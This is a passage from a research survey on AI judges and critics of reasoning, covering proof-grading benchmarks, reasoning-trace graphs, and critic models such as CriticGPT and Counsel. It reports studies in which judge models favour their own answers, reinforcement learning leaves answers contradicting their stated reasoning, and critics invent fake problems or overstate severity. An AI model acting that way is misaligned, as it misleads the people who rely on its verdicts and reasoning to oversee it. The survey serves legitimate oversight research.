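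The process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 on the same task in Hard2Verify. The team used 100 solutions to choose the model's score cut-off and tested it on another 100. It rejected 64 of the 82 flawed solutions but located the first error in only 23, and it passed only 10 of the 18 sound ones. The two benchmarks differ in their problems, the models that wrote the solutions and the labelling rules, so it isn't clear how much each difference contributed to the lower score.

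Training data may be part of the explanation, since PRMs mostly learn from problems with short answers. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains judges on written proofs whose step labels come from Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. On four of five benchmarks, these judges beat judges trained on PRM800K's human labels. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the Lean labels from the benefit of training on proofs.

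The PRM did badly, but much better than random guessing. A judge that flipped a coin to decide whether a solution was flawed, and then picked one of about nine steps at random, would have an F1 of roughly 10. Pandit and colleagues describe the PRM's result as well below random guessing, but they set random guessing at 50, which is far too high for a task that requires naming a step.

Balanced accuracy can mislead on this task. Llama-3.3-70B passed 41 of the 42 sound solutions but located only 2 of the 158 first errors. Its balanced accuracy was (97.6 + 1.3) / 2, or 49.4, which looks mediocre but not useless. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct located 16 first errors, yet its balanced accuracy was 26.5 because it passed only 18 sound solutions. F1 ranks Qwen higher, at 16.4 compared with 2.5 for Llama.

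Llama scored 58.0 on ProcessBench, so it can find errors in easier mathematics. Like Llama, other weak judges accepted nearly all the correct steps in these proofs and most of the incorrect ones.

### Longer reasoning and repeated judging

Judges scored higher when they reasoned for longer. On the every-step task, gpt-oss-120b rose from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest, and the smaller gpt-oss-20b rose from 59.7 to 70.9. Running the smaller model up to 16 times at the lowest setting and taking a majority vote on each step brought almost no improvement. Pandit and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning helps more than repeated short attempts because a judge has to work through a proof in order.

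The voting rule may be at least as much to blame. If only 3 of 16 readings notice a subtle error, a majority vote discards the objection. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of combining judges on the same benchmark. Majority voting caught only 38% to 63% of wrong steps, depending on the panel. Keeping every objection any judge raised gave most of the benefit of using several judges. Having the judges discuss their objections did better than that in four of six panels, but worse in the other two.

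Three copies of gpt-oss-120b scored 82.3 after discussion, while the best copy alone scored about 69. The real gain is probably smaller, because the same model scored 74.6 in the 2025 test with a different prompt. Still, judging all 200 solutions this way cost $12.35, while a single pass by Claude Opus 4.6 cost $79.13 and scored 73.7.

### Judging one's own work

Pandit and colleagues also had the three solution-writing models judge their own and each other's steps. Gemini accepted 92.9% of its own correct steps but only 85.1% of GPT-5's. It also caught the smallest share of errors in its own solutions. This may be favouritism, or Gemini's errors may have been harder to see, since GPT-5 also caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's solutions. All three judges caught the largest share of errors in Claude's solutions.

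Later results from other fields are mixed. *Verification Mirage* (2026), which tests models on medical questions about images, had six judges assess the same answers without knowing which model wrote them. Judges tended to favour their own answers, and on average the preference was stronger when those answers were wrong. In *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?* (2026), on proofs about computer code, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 were stricter with models from their own families, while GPT-5.2 accepted no incorrect proofs from any family. A developer who wants a model to judge its own work would have to test that model on that kind of work.

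### Whether judging is easier than solving

For each problem, Pandit and colleagues compared the share of steps a model wrote correctly with the share it later judged correctly. The second share was nearly always higher, which they take as a sign that judging is easier than solving.

This is weak evidence, because it shows only that the judges did better than accepting every step without reading it. Suppose 6 of a solution's 10 steps are right. A judge that accepts all 10 agrees with the experts on 6, which matches the model's score as a solver. A judge that catches one error and raises no false alarms agrees on 7, which is already higher than the solver score.

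Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, offer better evidence. The models they tested wrote proofs in a simple logical notation that a program can check. The models often made an invalid inference in a proof but rejected the same inference when they saw it on its own. Recognizing a bad inference can evidently be easier than avoiding it, at least when someone has already picked it out, but a judge reading a long proof has to find it first.

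However, the judges that caught the most errors in Hard2Verify were roughly the ones best at solving hard problems. Judging a solution may require some ability to solve the problem, even if judging is easier.

### Grading written proofs in 2026

Surprisingly, GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-5 on Hard2Verify. Wang, Singh and colleagues gave it the original every-step prompt, and it scored 85.3, against GPT-5's 85.8. With their own prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 69.5. Gemini 2.5 had scored 83.1, but with a different prompt, so the lower score doesn't show that Gemini got worse. The new prompt asks for a list of specific defects and the steps each one concerns. A judge that cites only the step where a mistake begins loses credit for every later step that inherits the mistake, which may partly explain why Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 62.5% of wrong steps.

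In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) asked six models to judge each olympiad proof as a whole, without showing them a reference solution. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models were also less consistent when asked about the same proof three times. A strict step-by-step prompt lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points, mainly because it made the model reject correct proofs.

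Showing the judge a reference proof seems to help small models catch up with larger ones. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) found that judges with a reference matched human pass-or-fail decisions on 80% to 88% of 200 olympiad proofs, but a judge that failed every proof would have matched 71.5%. Judging all 200 cost $0.32 with gpt-oss-120b and $32.45 with Claude Opus 4.7, and the cheaper model did no worse. Grayzel suggests that a reference leaves the judge less to work out for itself.

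The more expensive models were still better at ranking proofs by quality. This may be why *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), which studies grading on a detailed scale, found that a strong underlying model does matter, along with a marking scheme for each problem.

Models still have difficulty awarding partial credit, even with a reference solution and marking scheme. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to six olympiad problems and asked for marks from 0 to 7. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements much more than small ones. A score of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Two experts reached 0.76. In the main comparison, models stayed below 0.70 with these aids, and the best reached only 0.53 without them. The study used only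 48 solutions, and planted errors may differ from the ones models make naturally.

Naik and colleagues found two common patterns in why judges accept flawed proofs. The judge may repeat the faulty argument and agree with it, or it may fill a gap with its own argument and then pass the proof as if the author had supplied it. One of their prompts uses the second habit by telling the judge to repair the proof and to fail it if the repair is more than trivial. With a set of 12 such prompts, gpt-oss-120b identified 137 of 140 errors, compared with 108 using the strictest single prompt. But used this way, some of the prompts also led it to reject many correct proofs.

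Another approach is to give the judge less to read at once. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, have a model rewrite a proof as self-contained blocks, each with its premises, conclusion and argument. A judge then checks each block. In one olympiad solution, an early result is that a set S cannot contain both d and −d. A later lemma uses this as if it meant that all nonzero members of S had the same sign. The set {1, −2} is a counterexample, and the error is much easier to see when the early result is next to the lemma that uses it. On Hard2Verify, the method wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof than direct judging while catching about as many errors.

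*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) separates finding possible errors from judging them. One model reads the whole solution and then smaller parts of it, listing everything that might be wrong. A second model decides whether each objection identifies a real error that is serious enough to invalidate the proof. With gpt-oss-120b in both roles and at most 5% of sound solutions rejected, the method caught 84.7% of flawed solutions in Hard2Verify, compared with 69.2% for voting. Both figures are somewhat optimistic because the team chose the cut-offs on the test data.

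On research-level proofs, the same comparison gave 58.0% against 35.9%. With stronger models, Nie and colleagues also found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints, and experts confirmed the mistakes. The main results still held after revision. In another paper, the method found a mistake that both human reviewers and 12 rounds of review with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro had missed.

As in ProcessBench, a critic in most of these tests gets no credit for its reasons, however good they are. In one example from Wang, Singh and colleagues, a proof claims that every root of rᵏ + rᵏ⁻¹ + … + r − k = 0 other than 1 has absolute value below 1. The critic points out that for k = 2 the left side factors as (r − 1)(r + 2), so −2 is a root. This is an excellent critique, though it could have added that the claim is backwards. If |r| is at most 1, the k powers can add up to k only when r = 1, so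 every other root has absolute value above 1.

Barkallah and colleagues did score critics' reasons, on 16 research-level proofs in which referees had found 24 errors. A critic got credit only if its objection matched a referee's. GPT-5.5 found 54% of the errors when it read the proofs directly and 66% when it checked them in blocks, a difference of about three errors. In both cases, roughly three-quarters of its objections matched a referee's. GPT-5.5 also compiled the list of errors from the referees' reports and decided which objections matched, so these figures depend on its judgement at every stage.

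## ReasoningFlow: whether the stated reasons lead to the answer

A reasoning model often writes a false step and later discards it. A judge can correctly flag that step without establishing whether the final answer is well supported. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) turns a reasoning trace into a graph, so that a reader can work backwards from the answer through the steps it depends on.

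Each point in the graph is a step, usually a sentence or part of one, and has a type such as planning, fact, reasoning, assumption, reflection or conclusion. Links run from earlier steps to later ones and come in 14 types. For example, an "infer" link joins a premise to what follows from it, and an "attack" link joins a statement to a later step that contradicts or corrects it.

In this invented trace, the question is how many 50 cm by 50 cm tiles will cover a 3 m by 4 m floor.

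1. Perhaps the perimeter helps. It is 2 × (3 + 4) = 15 m.
2. No, what matters is the area.
3. The area is 3 × 4 = 12 m².
4. That is about the size of a tennis court.
5. Each tile covers 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 m².
6. 12 ÷ 0.5 = 24.
7. The answer is 24 tiles.

Steps 1, 4 and 5 are false. Working backwards from step 7 leads to step 6, then to steps 3 and 5, and then to the question. The model abandons step 1's branch in step 2, and no later step uses the remark about the tennis court. Only the error in step 5 affects the answer, which should be 48.

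If step 6 were instead 12 ÷ 0.25 = 48, it would still draw on step 5 for the size of a tile, but the model would have ignored the error there and reached the right answer. Lee and colleagues call an error "unused" if it has no path to an answer, "neglected" if it has a path to a right answer, and "faithful" if it has a path to a wrong one. "Faithful" here means only that the error carried through to the answer.

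### Most errors never reached the answer

Lee and colleagues made graphs of 1,260 traces from five models, three of them reasoning models. The tasks were competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and debate topics. In the reasoning models' mathematics and science traces, 79.6% of errors did not connect to the answer, 6.0% connected to an answer that was still right, and 14.4% led to a wrong one.

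These figures are averages over six combinations of model and subject, so the 61 errors that gpt-oss-120b made in mathematics count as much as the 3,398 that QwQ-32B made in science. Pooling all 8,134 errors gives about 83%, 6% and 11%. About 95% of the errors come from the science questions, which are multiple-choice. Lee and colleagues point out that a model can write the wrong structure for a molecule and still pick the right option, which is much less likely when it has to produce a number.

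The three reasoning models averaged about 12 errors per trace. A filter that discarded every trace with a false step would therefore probably discard most of their traces, including many whose final argument is good. The two models without reasoning training made fewer errors, but only about 44% of those were unused. This contrast isn't consistent, though, since 90% of the mathematics errors made by one of the two, DeepSeek-V3, were unused.

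### How reliable the links and labels are

Four of the authors first labelled 31 traces by hand, with two people labelling each trace. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.89 for step types and 0.92 for links. They all used the same division of the traces into steps, which removed one possible source of disagreement.

Gemini models labelled the other traces. Compared with the human labels, they scored an F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.865 on step types but only 0.646 on links. The link score was 0.869 when the team instead compared 30 automatic graphs with versions a person had corrected. That method is lenient, because someone who edits a graph will often leave a debatable link alone. The automatic graphs cost about $2 each.

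To label errors, a Gemini model judged one reasoning step at a time, seeing only the question and earlier steps at most two links away. It distinguished steps that were wrong in themselves from steps that followed correctly from a wrong premise. The authors checked 153 of the steps it flagged and found 94 clear errors, 29 partial ones and 30 false alarms. They did not estimate how many errors the model missed.

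False alarms matter most for the neglected errors. If the judge flags a sound step in reasoning that reaches a right answer, that step counts as a neglected error. About a fifth of the flags were false alarms, and neglected errors make up only 6% of the total, so many of the neglected errors may not be errors.

The finding that most errors go unused is much more secure. Of the 30 unused errors that ReasoningFlow examined, only 3 were labelled unused because the graph was missing a link. In 12 cases the model had switched to another approach, and in 10 it had corrected itself. When GPT-5.1 replaced Gemini in drawing the graphs for DeepSeek-R1's mathematics traces, the unused share hardly changed (from 89.3% to 89.7%). But the share of errors that led to a wrong answer fell from 7.0% to 1.1%, so the graphs are a poor guide to how often errors lead to wrong answers.

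Readers can also use such graphs to inspect an answer. *Reasoning Consensus* (Parulekar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) merges 12 traces from four models into one graph and follows the best-supported steps back from each competing answer. In a test, 18 volunteers found the main reason for an answer and the point where two answers diverged about as accurately with these graphs as with the raw traces. They took a median of 3.4 minutes per question with the graphs and 5.1 with the raw traces. The volunteers also checked 90 extracted steps and judged 64% fully grounded in the original trace, 32% partly grounded and 3% unsupported.

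"Best-supported" here means that many traces contain the step, which Parulekar and colleagues warn does not verify that it is correct. On one tax-law question, 8 of the 12 traces contained the same wrong assumption about who the taxpayer was.

### Which errors a critic should report

Someone deciding whether to trust the answer of 24 tiles needs to know about the error in step 5 but can ignore the one about the tennis court. A student learning from the trace, or a developer training a model on it, has reason to care about both. The most useful critique would report both errors and whether the answer depends on each.

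Some steps shouldn't count as errors under any definition. A plan such as "let me try the perimeter" is neither true nor false, and a proof by contradiction starts from an assumption that its author expects to refute. Judges that grade every step alike can mark such steps as errors. Lee and colleagues report that 24% to 51% of the errors that leading process reward models (PRMs) flagged in these traces were on planning or reflection steps.

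*InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses a much narrower definition for training. It targets only the first error that derails a failed solution and excludes mistakes that the model recovers from. A model with 4 billion parameters compares its failed solution with a reference solution, identifies the step containing that error and writes a replacement. The team tried this on 334 problems that the model had failed 128 times each, then sampled 32 continuations per problem.

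| Where the model continued from | Continuations with a right answer | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| After the wrong step | 0.071% | 29 |
| Just before the wrong step | 0.073% | 31 |
| After the replacement step | 1.56% | 80 |

Deleting the wrong step made almost no difference, although it had helped far more in the backtracking experiment on BIG-Bench Mistake, where the tasks were simple. On problems this hard, the model apparently goes wrong again unless it is given a better step, so a critic's correction may be more useful than the location of the error.

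The replacements depended heavily on the reference solution. Without it, only 0.17% of continuations succeeded. Yang and colleagues discarded replacements that revealed the final answer, but a replacement could still contain a key idea from the reference.

Their definition suits training because the developer already knows which solutions failed. A critic judging a solution to a new problem doesn't know whether it failed, and must work out from the text whether the model withdrew a false step or went on to use it. The definition also misses correct answers that depend on an error, because it covers only failed solutions.

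### False steps that researchers inserted

To test recovery directly, von Recum and colleagues inserted errors into models' own reasoning. They chose problems that all nine of their open reasoning models had solved and cut each correct trace at five points. At each cut, they added a wrong step or an invented fact written by another model, then had the original model continue eight times. They counted a recovery if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer.

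In one problem, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a result 12 less than nine times the number. The invented fact was that nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than the number with a 5 in front. The model immediately generated an objection and returned to the condition in the problem.

The models usually recovered, although errors near the start did more harm. In one comparison, with edits 30% of the way through the trace, QwQ-32B recovered 99% of the time, a model with 8 billion parameters 94%, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion, 65%. The two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps separated by some of their own reasoning.

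Expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check", became more common just after an edit and returned to their usual level within about five sentences. Doubt seems to help models recover. When the team paraphrased a model's earlier reasoning to sound more confident without changing its content, accuracy fell more consistently than it did after a wrong step. But adding the word "Wait" after a wrong step raised the recovery rate by less than one percentage point.

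Recovery also takes extra text. After a wrong step, seven of the nine models wrote 9% to 20% more than in their original traces. Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote about 390% more, but it wrote 404% more after a harmless addition, so the error probably didn't cause the increase.

These results probably make recovery look easier than it is. The paper's example of a "wrong" step only restates the condition in the problem, so it is correct, and a model that continues from it has nothing to recover from. Every model could also already solve the problems used. The small models in Theron's experiment, which had no reasoning training, recovered much less often from their own first errors. A model may also be less likely to reject its own mistake than one a researcher inserted.

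### Asking only whether the answer follows

A judge can check whether the reasons support the answer without checking whether they are true. In *SAIL-RL* (2025), the judge sees only the reasoning and the answer, and is instructed to ignore factual errors. If the reasoning includes the claim that 1 + 1 = 3 and the answer is 3, the pair passes. The tile trace would pass too, because its answer, 24, is the result of its last calculation. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) has a judge check separately whether the reasoning contains false premises and whether the conclusion follows from them.

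*Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) describes several ways an answer can lack support from the reasoning given for it. In a "reasoning reversal", the reasoning points to one conclusion and the answer gives another. Digital Socrates calls this an inconsistent answer. In "reasoning abandonment", the answer doesn't reflect considerations raised in the reasoning. "Perfunctory reasoning" is too thin to have plausibly produced the answer.

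Judges seem fairly good at spotting reversals. *AutoRubric* (2025), which studies models that reason about images, reports a hand check of 100 judged outputs. The judge found over 85% of the mismatches between reasoning and answer, and over 90% of its flags were correct. Spotting a reversal is easier than finding a false step because the judge only has to compare two conclusions.

Training can make such mismatches more common. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025) reports that models' answers contradicted their reasoning more often after training with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that usually rewards correct final answers. A model can earn that reward even if its reasoning supports a different answer.

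Bad justifications are harder for a judge to reject when the answer is right. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models to write a right answer with a deliberately wrong justification, then to assess what they had written. They also ran the test with good justifications. The scores below are corrected for chance, so 0 is what guessing would give and 1 is perfect agreement between the model's roles as writer and judge.

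| Model | Right answer, right reason | Right answer, wrong reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5 | 0.82 | −0.05 |

For wrong reasons, the agreement score averaged 0.58 across all ten models, which means agreement in 79% of cases if guessing would be right half the time. When the models wrote deliberately incomplete reasons, their later verdicts agreed with the instruction no better than chance.

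On the same assumption about guessing, GPT-5 approved about half of the justifications it had been instructed to get wrong. It may often miss a bad justification when the answer is right, or it may often have written a good one by mistake and then correctly approved it. The test can't distinguish these possibilities because nobody labelled the justifications independently. The scores for individual models are also imprecise, with standard errors of up to about 0.2. High agreement doesn't prove good judgement either. In a medical comparison by Mancoridis and Hitzig, models that agreed with themselves more also tended to repeat more physician-confirmed mistakes.

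### When a verdict contradicts its own reasons

A critic's explanation should also support its verdict. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) had five models decide whether pieces of code met their requirements and explain each verdict. GPT-4o then checked whether each explanation supported the verdict, without judging the code. Each model reviewed more than 1,400 pieces of code under two prompts, one of which also asked for a corrected version of any rejected code.

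GPT-4o contradicted itself 61 times, or in about 2% of its reviews. In 93% of those cases, it rejected the code but gave reasons for accepting it. Gemini 2.0 Flash had 147 contradictions, about 5% of its reviews, and in 88% of them it accepted the code but described defects in it. Mistral Small had 158, the most of the four models with reported counts. GPT-4o also did the checking, so its own low count deserves some caution.

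Asking for a corrected version didn't reliably improve the explanations. On one set of problems, the number of contradictory or unclear explanations rose from 60 to 89 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but fell from 141 to 97 for Gemini.

An explanation can also agree with a correct verdict but give the wrong cause. When models correctly rejected faulty code, their explanations matched the recorded symptom, such as wrong output, in 91% to 100% of cases, but matched the recorded type of bug in only 38% to 75%.

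The bug-type figures are probably too harsh. In Jin and Chen's main example, a loop that counts digits stops when a number reaches 12 instead of 0. The model identified the faulty condition and gave the correct value, but it described the problem as missing logic. Because the bug was recorded as a misused value, the explanation counted as a mismatch, even though a programmer could have used it to fix the code.

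### Support in the text and influence inside the model

*SAVeR²* (2026) uses a rubric that requires an answer to be the "sole product" of the reasoning, and calls such an answer faithful. But a judge that reads only the text can't tell whether anything else produced it.

Lee and colleagues tested how closely the links in their graphs match how much one step influences another inside the model. They hid an earlier step from the model and measured how much this changed the probabilities of the words in a later step. If the model relied on its written premises, hiding a premise should usually have a larger effect than hiding an unrelated step.

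The measured effects predicted the links in the graph better than chance, but not significantly better than a rule that linked each step to the ones just before it. This was true for both models tested, QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B, in mathematics and in science. Among 30 of the strongest effects between steps with no link in the graph, seven corresponded to links that the graph should have included. In the other 23, the steps were unrelated or only distantly connected in the text.

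The experiment shows that a clear link in the text is weak evidence of influence inside the model. In the tile trace, 24 follows from the area in step 3 and the tile size in step 5, so a judge of support would be right to pass it. But the model could have recalled 24 from a similar problem and written a calculation to match. The experiment doesn't prove that the written reasons were unfaithful, because nearby steps tend to affect each other's wording whatever their logical relation, and hiding a premise may do little if the model has repeated it elsewhere.

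## OpenAI's critics and Counsel: people checking the critiques

Most tests of critics ignore the reasons that critics give. Checking those reasons, which is called meta-verification, means reading the critique and deciding whether the flaw it describes exists and justifies the verdict. OpenAI relied on people to do this in two studies. The developers of DeepSeekMath-V2, a mathematical model, later trained a model to do it. The critics in OpenAI's studies examined summaries and computer code, not explanations, but critiques of explanations are hard to check for much the same reasons.

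### Flaws that people would have missed

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to summarize one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticize the summaries. In one example, the narrator describes a quiet king who does every job himself, and the text ends with the words "Minecraft Steve". The summary places the story in a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the summary should mention that the setting is a video game.

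The main experiment tested whether a model's critiques help people find flaws. Workers read a summary and listed as many flaws as they could. For half of the summaries, they also saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt with a click and then edit. Some summaries came from the model, some from people doing their best, and some from people who had planted a subtle flaw. Workers listed about 50% more flaws when they saw the model's critiques.

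The extra flaws might not have been real. Workers edited only about 15% of the critiques they adopted, so they could have been accepting false ones because they sounded right. The team therefore asked the people who had written the misleading summaries, and knew what was wrong with them, to check the workers' critiques.

| Misleading summaries | Without the model's critiques | With them |
|---|---|---|
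| Workers who found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Critiques the summary's author judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The share of valid critiques hardly changed, so the model's help led people to more real flaws. But more than a quarter of the critiques in each condition were invalid, even though a worker had approved every one. A few of these may have been rejected unfairly, since an author might resist criticism of the parts of a summary that were meant to be good.

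Many of the extra flaws were minor, and the most common complaint was that a summary had left something out. Such complaints are hard to judge because people disagree about what a summary has to include. Workers who compared critiques agreed on which was more helpful only about 75% of the time.

### Detecting a flaw and describing it

Saunders and colleagues also wanted to know whether a model can describe every flaw that it can detect. They compared three abilities: generating an answer, discriminating (giving a yes-or-no verdict on whether an answer has a flaw) and critiquing. To put all three on one scale, they measured the quality of the answer that each ability leads to:

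1. Generating: take a single answer from the model.
2. Discriminating: take two answers and keep the one that the model's own verdict favours.
3. Critiquing: take two answers, have the model critique both, and keep the one with the less serious flaw. A person decides how serious each flaw is, and an invalid critique counts as the least serious.

In an invented example, 60% of a model's summaries are flawless. Choosing between two summaries by the model's verdict raises the share to 76%, and choosing by its critiques raises it to 70%. A perfect chooser would reach 84%, because both summaries are flawed 16% of the time. The 10-point gap between generating (60%) and critiquing (70%) shows how much a person gains from the critiques. The 6-point gap between critiquing and discriminating (76%) suggests that the model can sometimes tell that a summary is poor but can't explain why to a person's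 satisfaction.

On real summaries, the models discriminated better than they critiqued, and the gap was about as large for big models as for small ones. Results varied on artificial tasks where a program could check the critiques. Models discriminated better than they critiqued on logic puzzles, where a critique has to name a condition that the answer breaks, but the reverse was true on addition and reading comprehension.

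The gap between critiquing and discriminating is hard to interpret. A model might reject a summary because it is written in the style of careless writers, without detecting any particular flaw. Critiquing also has an advantage, because the model can offer a doubtful objection and let a person decide whether it is right.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, found another problem when they trained discriminators, models that judge whether someone has inserted a bug into a piece of code. In the 10% of cases where their largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. A discriminator's verdict is therefore a poor measure of what a model can detect.

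### Inserted bugs, fake problems and nitpicks

The main subject of that second OpenAI study was CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that reviews code written by ChatGPT. Its critiques consist of comments attached to quoted pieces of the code. Most of the training data, and one of the two main tests, used bugs that people had inserted on purpose:

1. A contractor edits ChatGPT's code to add a subtle bug.
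2. The contractor describes the bug as if they had caught it in a code review.
3. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the team didn't strictly enforce this.
4. Contractors compare four critiques of the altered code side by side, without knowing who or what wrote them.

Raters scored each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it included the known bug, whether it missed any severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick, whether it contained a "fake problem", how concise it was and how good it was overall.

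The known bug gives raters something definite to look for, and they agreed with one another more often about whether a critique included it than about nitpicks or coverage. But knowing about one bug doesn't help a rater decide whether the critic's other comments are true, and any fake problems will be among them.

CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. The other main test used bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself and that a person had already noticed. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critique of these bugs to a person's 63% of the time.

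CriticGPT's critiques also contained many more fake problems and nitpicks than people's did, though fewer than ChatGPT's did when it was prompted to act as a critic. When people edited CriticGPT's critiques, the results covered about as many serious problems as the originals and contained fewer fake ones. Yet raters preferred the edited critiques to unaided human ones only 60% of the time, no more often than they preferred CriticGPT's unedited critiques to unaided human ones. Overall preferences are evidently not very sensitive to fake problems.

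In one example, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called /safedir. Its code checked whether the file's full path starts with "/safedir". CriticGPT wrote that someone could get around this with a similarly named folder, which is correct because "/safedir-old" also passes the check. It also correctly flagged symbolic links, which are entries in one folder that point to a file somewhere else. But the function it recommended, `os.path.commonpath`, only compares the text of the paths, so it would stop the first attack but not the second.

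CriticGPT then criticized the code for opening files only for reading, on the grounds that people might want to write to them. The task didn't mention writing, so this is a nitpick at best, but CriticGPT wrote that it could create "unintended vulnerabilities". McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the critique overstates the severity of its lesser points.

### Finding more and inventing more

A critique with more comments is more likely to include the real bug, and also more likely to include a fake one. McAleese and colleagues found the same pattern across models, since those that invented more bugs also caught more. They dealt with this by generating 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and keeping the one with the highest value of

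reward + m × number of comments,

where the reward is another model's prediction of how highly people would rate the critique, and m is a number the developer chooses. Suppose one critique has a reward of 3.0 and two comments, and another has a reward of 2.2 and four comments. If m is 0.2, the shorter critique wins by 3.4 to 3.0. If m is 0.5, the longer one wins by 4.2 to 4.0. At the settings the team tried, CriticGPT's chosen critiques averaged between two and five comments.

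The best setting of m depends on who reads the critique. A few false alarms may not bother a programmer who can run the code, but they might lead someone who can't check them to "fix" code that was fine. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for people who rate answers to train models. People who edited CriticGPT's critiques achieved a better combination of coverage and accuracy than CriticGPT did alone at any setting of m.

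The team also ran a version of CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that one reviewer had rated "flawless". Most of these answers weren't code. When the critic flagged a problem, a second reviewer read the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second reviewer gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

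This comparison favours the critic, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, whereas the 6% apparently comes from "flawless" answers in general. A persuasive critique may also have led some people to lower a rating unfairly. In about three-quarters of the cases people reviewed, the critic's complaint did not point to a serious problem.

In the most direct test of whether critiques lead people to the truth, contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming problem, one that passed a set of automatic tests and one that failed. They had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. Critiques of both solutions didn't help them significantly. The problems were so hard that McAleese and colleagues had needed many attempts to get even one correct solution, and they suspect this is why the early critic they used couldn't find the bugs. Critics may be least useful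 on hard problems like these, where people most need help.

### Right step, wrong reason

*Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) separately recorded whether each critique of an AI agent pointed to the right place and whether its reason was right, which CriticGPT's raters didn't do. The agents handled customer support for a shop and analysed data, working in steps such as looking up a customer's order or running a piece of code. Three judges examined each step and wrote a critique if they found an error. One judge was a Qwen3 model, and the other two were the same gpt-oss model at different levels of reasoning effort.

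Experienced data scientists then gave each critique one of three labels:

- "Spot on": the step contains an error and the critique explains it correctly.
- "Poor reasoning" in the correct location: the step contains an error, but the critique's explanation is wrong or inadequate.
- "Should not have flagged": the step doesn't contain an error.

The counts below combine both kinds of task. The last two columns are calculated from them.

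| Judge | Spot on | Poor reasoning | Should not have flagged | Right step | Right step and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 250 | 112 | 68 | 84% | 58% |
| gpt-oss-120b, low effort | 157 | 109 | 187 | 59% | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 148 | 68 | 32 | 87% | 60% |
| All three | 555 | 289 | 287 | 75% | 49% |

The judges picked a step with a real error 844 times, but in 289 of those cases, about a third, they didn't explain the error properly. A test of location alone would count all 844 as successes. Pisupati and colleagues report that their strongest judge scored about 88% on location and 65% on reasoning, but no judge scores quite that high when its counts are combined.

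gpt-oss did much better with more reasoning effort, producing 93 more correct critiques and 119 fewer false alarms. The best judge depended on the task. On data analysis, 60% of high-effort gpt-oss's critiques were spot on, compared with 43% of Qwen3's, while on customer support Qwen3 was slightly ahead, by 63% to 58%. The data-analysis figures come from only about 50 critiques per judge.

All these percentages measure precision, the share of a judge's flags that are correct. They don't measure how many errors the judges missed, because the annotators looked only at runs in which some judge had flagged an error, and labelled only the flagged steps. A judge that flagged one error correctly and missed all the others would score 100%. Pisupati and colleagues chose this design to save time, since checking the flags took 20 to 30 minutes per run and finding the missed errors would have meant evaluating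 every unflagged step from scratch.

Some judges missed more errors than others. Qwen3 and high-effort gpt-oss have almost the same precision, but gpt-oss wrote 250 correct critiques and Qwen3 only 148. Qwen3 therefore failed to correctly explain at least 102 of the errors that gpt-oss explained correctly. Nobody knows how many errors all three judges missed.

Some of the false alarms probably come from the experiment's design. The judges saw only the steps up to the one they were judging, while the annotators saw the whole run. In one example, a judge objected to a step that was reasonable given what the agent did later. The judges were also instructed to report any error, including inefficiency, whereas Digital Socrates was instructed not to be picky. There is no label for nitpicks, so a true but trivial objection presumably counts as spot on.

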